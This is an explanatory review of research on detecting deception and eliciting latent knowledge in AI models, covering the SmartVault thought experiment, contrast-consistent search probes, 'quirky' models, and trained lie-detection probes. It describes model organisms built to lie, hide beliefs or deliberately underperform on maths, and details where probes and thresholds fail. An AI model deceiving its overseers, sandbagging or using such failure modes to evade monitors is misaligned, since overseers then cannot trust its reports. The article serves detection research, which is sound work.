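# Detecting deception and eliciting latent knowledge by looking inside AI models

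## What a model knows and what it says

Detecting deception and eliciting latent knowledge are closely related problems in AI safety. Both concern AI systems that hold information their output does not reveal. A chatbot may repeat a popular error even though it has learned the correct fact, and a security system may show its owners a reassuring picture even though its own calculations imply a burglary. People mostly judge such systems by their answers. Researchers on these problems look for ways to check those answers against the system's internal workings, or to train the system so that its answers match the information it holds.

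*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 300 works, focusing on *inner interpretability*, meaning methods that explain a neural network through its internal parts (weights, neurons, subnetworks, representations) and not only through its inputs and outputs. It calls a system *deceptive* if the system gives false or incomplete information when it could give true and complete information. It defines *latent knowledge* as something a system "knows" but shows no signs of knowing. Its example is a language model that outputs "bats are blind" in some contexts despite having the knowledge that this is false.

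That definition of deception depends on capability and has no condition about intent, so the bat-babbling model qualifies even if nothing in it aims to mislead anyone. Read literally, the definition also covers a model whose summary omits details it could have included. Later lie-detection studies test for *lies*, which they define more narrowly as statements the model believes to be false, again without requiring intent to mislead. A model that keeps quiet about a theft deceives by Räuker and colleagues' definition but tells no lie, so a lie detector could miss every such omission and still work as designed. Anyone testing a lie detector also first needs a way to establish what the model believes, which is a hard problem in its own right.

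A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. The activations of one layer form a vector, a point in a high-dimensional space. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from these vectors. To build a truth probe, for example, researchers might run true and false sentences through the network and train the classifier to predict from the activations which sentences are true. Räuker and colleagues warn that a probe may fail because it is too simple to find information that is there, and that a probe's success does not prove that the network uses what the probe found.

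Researchers often evaluate detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case (a lie, say) a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.0. To have cases where they know the right answer, researchers build *model organisms*, which are models they train to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal that the model denies.

Why should any of this be hard? Räuker and colleagues give three reasons:

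- By definition, nobody can identify deceptive behaviour or latent knowledge by observing the model's deployment behaviour alone.
- The model's concepts may not match those that people use, and then somebody needs a method of *ontology translation* to map one set onto the other.
- It is unclear how far a person can interpret a system that is superhuman at the task in question.

The point about behaviour applies only to deployment. A model that calls bats blind in casual conversation may get the answer right in a zoology quiz, and an investigator who can stage situations and repeat questions may catch contradictions that ordinary use never exposes. Such tests fail when the model behaves the same way in every situation the investigator can think of.

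### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its usual name, often shortened to ELK, and its standard example. In the example, an AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but many of the action sequences available to the AI are too complicated for them to follow. So they train a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera will show afterwards. The owners judge which predicted footage looks good, and a search procedure picks actions accordingly.

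Some actions produce good-looking footage by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the swap or tampering somewhere in its computation, because it causes the picture. The predictor therefore contains a fact that would change the owners' minds but doesn't appear in the footage.

The owners could try asking the network what happened. They add a second output, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter requires correct answers, which the owners can supply only when they can tell what happened. They therefore train it on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues find this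 plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

They object that a quite different reporter would pass the same training. To make this precise, they suppose that the predictor and the owners each reason with a *Bayes net*, a graph whose nodes stand for facts and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. The predictor's net might have a node for each position in space, recording what is there. A person's net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The *direct translator* is a reporter that maps the predictor's nodes onto the person's. It searches the positions for the diamond and answers from what it finds. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out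 what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Consider four nights in the vault, and on each the question whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain sight | An empty pedestal | No | No |
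| A robber tapes a crooked photo over the lens, then takes the diamond | A crooked photo | No | No |
| A robber feeds the camera a flawless fake image, then takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

The owners can label the first three nights with confidence and include them in the training data, and both reporters get all three right. They cannot include the fourth night, the only one on which they needed the reporter, because they would label it wrong themselves. If they ended up with the human simulator and used it to vet plans, the search would again favour any plan that fools people.

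### Which reporter training would find

With perfect labels, the human simulator and the translator both make no errors, and Christiano and colleagues write that it is "not obvious" which of the two reporters gradient descent would find. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. They do identify conditions that favour the simulator, one of which is bad labels. If the training data includes the fourth night with the owners' mistaken "yes" as its label, the simulator scores four out of four and the translator three, so training favours the wrong reporter.

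The size of the predictor matters too. When the predictor is small, a penalty on complexity can favour the translator, which needs only a dictionary, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor becomes bigger and stranger. The simulator's complexity stays fixed because it depends only on the human model, so past some size the penalty favours the simulator.

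Mismatched ontologies make this worse. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which the survey calls ontology translation. The standard example is an AI that represents the world as atoms while its owners think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues consider such a neat mismatch unlikely and worry far more about messy ones, where the AI's internal categories don't correspond cleanly to human concepts. A mismatch also undermines the natural solution of teaching human labellers the predictor's better model of the world so that they can label the hard nights as well. If that model has no node for "diamond", people who adopt it can predict the footage perfectly and still be unable to say where the diamond is.

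All of this is worst-case reasoning. It takes the form of a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" wins by describing one coherent scenario, however unlikely, where it fails. Such a counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but it provides little evidence about how often the method would fail on real networks. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

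Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to submit proposals for eliciting latent knowledge. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and awarded $274,000 in all, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal won if it got past the counterexamples the center had listed so far. That is far short of solving the problem, and the center had further counterexamples to the winning ideas.

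Sam Marks won one of the prizes for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous, meaning that its answers should not jump when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber hides the theft of a diamond by raising a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. He raises the screen faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames and leaves no trace in the footage. The direct translator answers almost identically about attempts nine and ten, because almost the same thing happened. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then reports it safe, so one could penalise it for that jump.

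But applying the penalty requires a measure of "a little", and the most direct one is the distance between the predictor's activations in the two cases. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in something like sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. With such a predictor, honest answers jump between neighbouring states, and the simulator's answers can easily be more continuous.

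### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the informal argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the training environment as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of chance variables, decisions and payoffs in which arrows stand for causal influence. An agent makes some observations, receives a question about a variable Y, and gives an answer D. The answer is honest if it is the most probable value of Y under the agent's own model of the world, given its observations. An honest answer can still be false, as when a football referee makes a wrong call because he trusts a mistaken linesman. An evaluator forms a best guess E about Y and rewards the agent when D matches E.

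The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some elsewhere.
- The training objective depends only on things the developers can observe, and the agent's beliefs are not among them.
- The agent and the developers carve up the world into the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch.
- The training strategy is *indifferent between robustly capable agents*. That is, of all the agents that act optimally in every training situation, it may, for all the developers know, output any one.

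The proof compares two goals. The first gives a reward of 1 when D = y\*, where y\* is the value of Y that is really most probable given the agent's observations, and 0 otherwise. This rewards the honest answer of an agent with an accurate model. The second gives a reward of 1 when D = E and 0 otherwise, which rewards agreement with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers are optimal for both goals, so no training situation distinguishes them. An agent that flawlessly pursues agreement with the evaluator everywhere gets a perfect score in training, so by the indifference assumption the strategy may output it. Outside training, E and y\* differ in some situation (on the fourth night, E is "yes" and y\* is "no"), and the agent then gives the evaluator's wrong answer although its own model indicates the right one.

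A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes during training. If the mistakes are *learnable*, meaning that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth, then every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator in almost all environments of a restricted kind. One restriction is that the agent's answer affects only its own payoff. Random mistakes that the agent cannot predict need not have this effect.

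The paper's title is stronger than its main theorem. The theorem establishes that training *may* yield a simulator, without estimating how likely that is, and it depends heavily on the indifference assumption. A training procedure with a built-in leaning towards honest agents would violate that assumption, and the complexity and continuity penalties were meant to supply such a leaning. The result therefore rules out certainty that feedback based only on behaviour will work, but it does not show that such feedback must fail, or even that it usually will. Because the theorem leaves out ontology mismatch, it shows that the ambiguity persists even when everyone shares the same concepts, but it does not cover the case that worried Christiano and colleagues most. It also does not apply to developers who can draw on more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability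 methods among the things they would like others to try.

### The case for looking inside

Access to a model's internals does not by itself resolve the ambiguity. The SmartVault's reporter already reads the predictor's activations, but it can still become a human simulator because its training rewards only its answers. A probe trained on human labels has much the same problem. It might learn "what is true" or "what people would believe", and the two match on examples that people label correctly.

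But the two reporters work differently inside even on the three easy nights, when all their answers agree. One uses the part of the computation that tracks the diamond, while the other uses only the footage and the actions. Christiano and colleagues conclude that telling them apart seems to require information beyond behaviour, since many different reporters will do well in training and some of them will behave badly afterwards. Räuker and colleagues turn to inner interpretability for a similar reason. It lets people examine the parts of a network's computation that may process latent knowledge, whether or not that knowledge ever affects the network's output. They thought probing had shown potential for this, and cited contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that looks for a truth-like direction in the activations without using labels.

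## Searching activations for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Instead of the labels an ordinary truth probe needs, they used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so their probabilities of being true should add up to 1. They expected few other features inside a language model to have this property, and much of the later dispute about CCS is about whether they were right.

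The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a set of yes-no questions and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (call this text x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a *contrast pair*.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last word, usually in the last layer.
3. Compute the mean of all the "Yes" activations and subtract it from each of them, then do the same for the "No" activations. The two texts in a pair differ in their final word and in whether they are true. Subtracting the means takes out the average effect of the final word.
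4. Feed the result to a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and passes it through a *sigmoid*, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Treat the output p(x) as the probability that text x is true.
5. Adjust the probe's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that output 0.5 for every text would make this loss zero, so Burns and colleagues added the *confidence loss*, the square of the smaller probability. The confidence loss isn't enough alone either, because a probe could make it zero by giving every text a probability of 0.

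Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to the "No" version. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) = 0.9 and 1 − p(x⁻) = 0.8, giving "Yes" a score of 0.85. A probe that gave 0.5 to both versions would have no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, so training moves the probe away from that solution.

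A probe that outputs 1 for true texts and 0 for false ones has zero CCS loss, and so does a probe that does the reverse. CCS therefore sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy. They also outlined a way to identify the true group without labels, using conjunctions of statements, but did not rely on it in their evaluation.

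### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, including T5 and GPT-J, on ten datasets ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They compared CCS with *calibrated zero-shot* answers, obtained by asking the model directly and shifting the threshold so that half of its answers fell on each side. On average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the calibrated answers. A linear probe trained with labels, which they treated as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much across prompt wordings as that of the calibrated answers.

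An average gain of four points would matter little if the model's own answers were always available and honest. The more relevant experiment put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to mislead the model. Most of the models answered as well as before, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found something in the activations that stayed accurate even when the model's answers became less accurate.

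Burns and colleagues noted in a footnote that UnifiedQA behaved much the same when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the prefix may have hurt it only because the text was unfamiliar. CCS was robust to the prefix when applied to the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. On the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%. The researchers did not test CCS on a model that actively lied, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

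A newer algorithm that also uses no labels has since outperformed CCS at getting correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared the two on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The newer algorithm scored 90.9%, while CCS scored 63.0% even with the best layer and direction chosen for it.

### Which feature does the probe find?

High accuracy shows that the probe's direction correlates with truth on the test questions, but not that the loss picked out truth itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss cannot pick out truth on its own.

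Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, say whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let a probe output 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the number is even, and 0 and 1 when it is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. This is the lowest loss possible, and the probe's answers count letters. A companion theorem starts from an arbitrary probe. Replace both of its probabilities p by 1 − p on whichever questions one likes, and its answers to those questions flip while the loss stays exactly the same. (This holds for a slightly corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.)

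The theorems show that such probes exist as functions, but a linear probe may be unable to compute the number of letters from the activations, and even if it could, training might not find that solution. A defender of CCS can therefore accept both theorems and still expect the method to find truth in practice. That expectation has to rest on truth being prominent in the activations, because the logic built into the loss does not favor it.

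Farquhar and colleagues then tested what happens when something else is more prominent. Using film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, they randomly appended "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. They fitted 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a less artificial version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose opinion everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly on the review itself. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

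*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) offers an explanation for why "Banana" matters even though it appears in both texts of a contrast pair and so should cancel out. A model may represent combinations of features, such as "ends in Banana and has the label positive", along their own directions, and these combinations differ between the two texts. Subtracting a single mean from the whole dataset removes only the average of these effects, and the remainder separates the banana prompts from the shed prompts.

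They therefore group similar contrast pairs together and subtract the means within each group. To avoid erasing truth along with the distraction, they group the pairs by the average of their two activations, in which the difference between true and false largely cancels. With random words in the prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained on labels. So at least some of the distraction can be removed without identifying the distracting feature in advance.

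Laurito and colleagues do not claim to have solved the harder problem of distinguishing what a model knows from what it represents someone else as believing. A flat-earther's beliefs are consistent too, because whoever thinks the earth is flat also denies that it is round. Adding logical constraints would therefore not exclude a feature that tracks someone else's beliefs, and the human simulator from the SmartVault would satisfy them all. Burns has replied that there should be only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and many famous people helps a model predict internet text.

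There is little direct evidence about how many such features models contain. The explicit "Alice thinks" experiment does not settle the question because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the one at the end. In another experiment, they showed examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, classified texts correctly unless the topic was a company, then tested new texts without giving any opinion on them. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies but did well on everything else. However, two simpler unsupervised methods mostly got the companies right, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the CCS failure on three other models.

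There is better evidence that consistency contributes little to the accuracy of CCS. Burns and colleagues also tried classifying by the *top principal component* of the differences between the activations in each pair, which is the direction in which these differences vary most. This method ignores consistency, but it scored 70.1% on average, almost as well as CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well. With only the confidence loss, mean accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency loss, it fell to between 60% and 70%.

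Their explanation is that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot. A direction with hardly any variation gives probabilities near 0.5 for everything, which are consistent but uninformative. If the contrast pairs differ mainly in truth, the high-variance direction is often the truth direction, and CCS works. On two harder datasets, which involve choosing causes and effects and judging whether a text implies a statement, accuracy was between 48% and 59%. Schouten and Bloem propose searching for directions where the inconsistency is small relative to the variation. This search has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights, and its accuracy is similar to that of CCS. It still returns whatever feature contrasts most cleanly, which need not be truth.

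### Negations and long conversations

A probe that tracks truth should keep working when the form of the sentences changes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that CCS and a method by Azaria and Mitchell that uses labels both fail to generalise in very basic ways.

Levinstein and Herrmann's clearest results are for probes trained with labels. They trained these probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for simple statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, which were left out of training, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. When some of the facts were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy on the negated statements fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised it only to between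 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

These figures may not apply to CCS, which at least trains on opposite answers to the same question. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth. But in the original paper, CCS trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than when Burns and colleagues trained it on each dataset separately. A defender can argue that a probe that had learned only a quirk of product reviews would not transfer this well.

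That defence covers short, isolated questions. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that 70 of 100 CCS runs reached at least 90% accuracy on generic factual questions with no conversation before them. When the same questions followed a longer conversation, those 70 probes often did worse than chance. The facts had not changed, so the probes had picked up something that, unlike truth, depended on context. This failure is more worrying than the banana result for monitoring deployed chatbots, because long conversations are normal use.

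### Models trained to err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that demonstrably represented the right answer but were trained to give a different one. None of the experiments above had such a model. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error if it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 21 + 34 = 65 true and 21 + 34 = 55 false.

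Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured how much of the gap each probe closed between a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained and tested on Alice's correct ones. The best method, logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) trained with labels on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC. The correct answer was thus still present in the activations while the model gave Bob's answer, and a probe trained without any Bob prompts could mostly recover it.

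In the more demanding test, the probes were trained only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, then were tested on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. For addition, the easy questions used small numbers. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87.

This result is encouraging for superhuman systems, whose supervisors, like the SmartVault's owners, could label only the easy questions. But the experiment only loosely imitates their situation. People know the answers to the hard questions here, and Bob's errors follow simple rules. The fine-tuning also taught the models to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, which may have kept the truth unusually easy to read from their activations. The transfer from easy to hard questions could fail in a system whose concepts differ from ours,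 the case that most worried Christiano and colleagues, even if it holds for larger sums.

CCS did worse than the labelled probes on this test, recovering 54% of the gap. Its supposed advantage is that it needs no labels, so one could fit it directly on all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's. When Mallen and colleagues did so, it recovered only 15%. They concluded that CCS gains nothing directly from being unsupervised. They did find it attractive that CCS probes rarely followed the model's output. Labelled probes sometimes did, mainly in the later layers, where they switched from the correct answer to Bob's. A CCS probe's performance on Alice's easy questions was also a good predictor of its performance on Bob's hard ones, which was much less true of the labelled probes.

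Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag suspect answers without finding the right ones. They recorded probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them. They counted a question as an anomaly if its outputs lay far from the centre. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The method did worse on datasets where fine-tuning had not made Bob's answers very different from Alice's, which suggests that it was reacting to more than the name.

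### When truth and the model's answer coincide

Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe trained on Alice alone could be detecting either the truth or the answer the model is about to give, because Alice's answers are correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who introduces himself as an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so the prescribed answer differs from the true bit only when the user is a rival.

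On ally trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical, so a truth probe trained only on these trials is also a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials, the two labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROC for detecting truth and its AUROC for detecting the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals on every trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, meaning it ranked almost every pair of trials the wrong way round. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or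 had stopped representing it.

Probes fitted on ally trials sometimes track the truth rather than the model's answer. Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In the models where the probe's readings were inverted for rivals, the probe often identified the truth perfectly at earlier layers, much as the quirky models' middle layers had given better results than their late ones. Testing a probe on more honest examples does not show whether it will track the truth or the answer. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified held-out ally trials without error but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

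The mixed probe's perfect score calls for caution because the probe trained on about twice as many examples and may be reading a stored copy of the prompt, which states the bit. Jayabahu also built a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B, but no model in that version deceived reliably. Being able to read the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 lies truthful at the strengths tested.

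Jayabahu's remedy works because truth and the prescribed answer differ in the rival trials, so the labels there can match one and not the other. Adding any number of honest examples would not help, since the two agree on all of them. The developers need cases in which the model deceives and they know the truth. If nobody has yet caught a model lying, ordinary use provides no such cases, and the developers would have to make a model lie about things they already know.

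## Training probes to detect lies

The easiest way to get lies out of a model is to ask for them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe on the difference between a model told to be honest and the same model told to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and later users of the method describe a recipe that runs roughly as follows:

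1. Take a simple factual statement, say about the size of the blue whale, and build two conversations around it. In one, the instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. In the other, they tell it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same reply into both, so the model doesn't write anything itself.
2. Cut off the end of the reply, so that it stops at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes it true or false. The probe then has only the effect of the instruction to learn from.
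3. Run both conversations through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reply.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these activations which instruction the model received.
5. To score a new reply, average the probe's output over its tokens.
6. Score a set of ordinary, harmless replies and find the value that only 1% of them exceed. Treat any reply above this threshold as a lie.

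The 1% in the last step is the *false-positive rate*, and choosing it means deciding how many false alarms to accept. Suppose one reply in a thousand is a lie and the probe catches 73% of lies. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 73 lies and about 1,000 honest replies, so only about one flagged reply in fifteen would be a lie.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by following the released code, which appeared to differ from the published method. The code pooled the token scores from all the harmless replies and set the threshold at their 99th percentile, whereas the method called for averaging the scores within each reply first, then setting the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless replies. With the threshold corrected, detection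 on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since the corrected threshold caught fewer lies, it must have been higher, so the original had presumably flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies.

A probe with a high AUROC can still have this problem, because AUROC measures how lies rank against honest replies in general, while a strict threshold depends on the few honest replies with the highest scores. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of the runs containing such claims at a false-positive rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%.

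### Different lies, different probes

The probe also raises false alarms on fiction and role-play, according to earlier work cited by Natarajan and colleagues. That work suggests such probes may partly separate factual from creative text. A monitor with this fault would flag a user's short story.

They also found that the instructions used in training affected a probe's performance far more than anything else they varied. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance and the layer only 2.7%. With the original pair, the AUROC was 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697.

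No single pair worked well on all ten datasets. The original pair averaged 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose those pairs after seeing the results, which a developer facing an unknown kind of lie couldn't do.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. A logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model was trying to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it was human. When the model denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the same probe scored 0.13, so it mostly ranked the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. A probe trained on examples of those denials reached 0.95, which shows that the activations did differ between the lies and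 the honest answers, but in a way the first probe had not learned.

### How to know that a model is lying

All these scores depend on the test cases being labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable labels for the cases that matter most. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Labelling a case of it requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

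It is hard to tell whether a model is deceiving strategically or by reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be acting by reflex, like the opossum. Training might even have taught it that the right answer depends on the user's name, in which case it isn't lying. The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues may also not have regarded Bob's answers as false.

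It can also be unclear whether a false statement elicited by a prompt is a lie. In one MASK scenario, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House, and after a breach, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, writing in the style of a novel and describing its own posture. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to a president. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini insisted on this so firmly that they think the prompt had changed its belief, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

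Testing only for lies, regardless of intent, avoids having to determine whether the model is acting strategically, but researchers still need to know what it believes. They can fine-tune a belief into a model, but they must then check whether the model acquired it, and a model trained to conceal the belief may not show it when they check. Reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, gives good labels when the model states an intention to deceive there. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, so a detector that can only spot written intentions would look perfect.

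Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones. They don't claim that the detectors will fail, but developers would want such a test before halting a deployment because of a probe's alarm.

### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to create better test cases. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then built 13 of their own from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning.

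To make each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour and collected the model's replies under those instructions. Another model lightly edited the replies, and the researchers then fine-tuned the original model on them with the instructions removed. One organism assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine form "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and then answers that it has no information. Other organisms invent academic citations or deliberately do badly on maths questions in English.

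Cooney and colleagues discarded every reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on written reasoning, which the models might have been reciting, so they also asked unfamiliar questions on which the belief would matter. The gender organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of such questions. This is better evidence of belief than there was for most earlier organisms, though it still depends on taking the written reasoning largely at face value.

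For comparison, they instructed 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that the models answered correctly under neutral instructions. The table gives median results on prompted lies by the original Qwen models and on lies by the organisms, for three detectors that do not read the chain of thought. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly classified as honest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

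| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still tended to rank lies above honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its threshold, which was set using ordinary chats, was wrong for these models.

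The probes' scores also fell for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in a model's instructions instead of training it in, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was again at chance, so it failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that fine-tuning was why it did worse on the fine-tuned models. All the detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but nobody has shown that this trend holds for trained lies.

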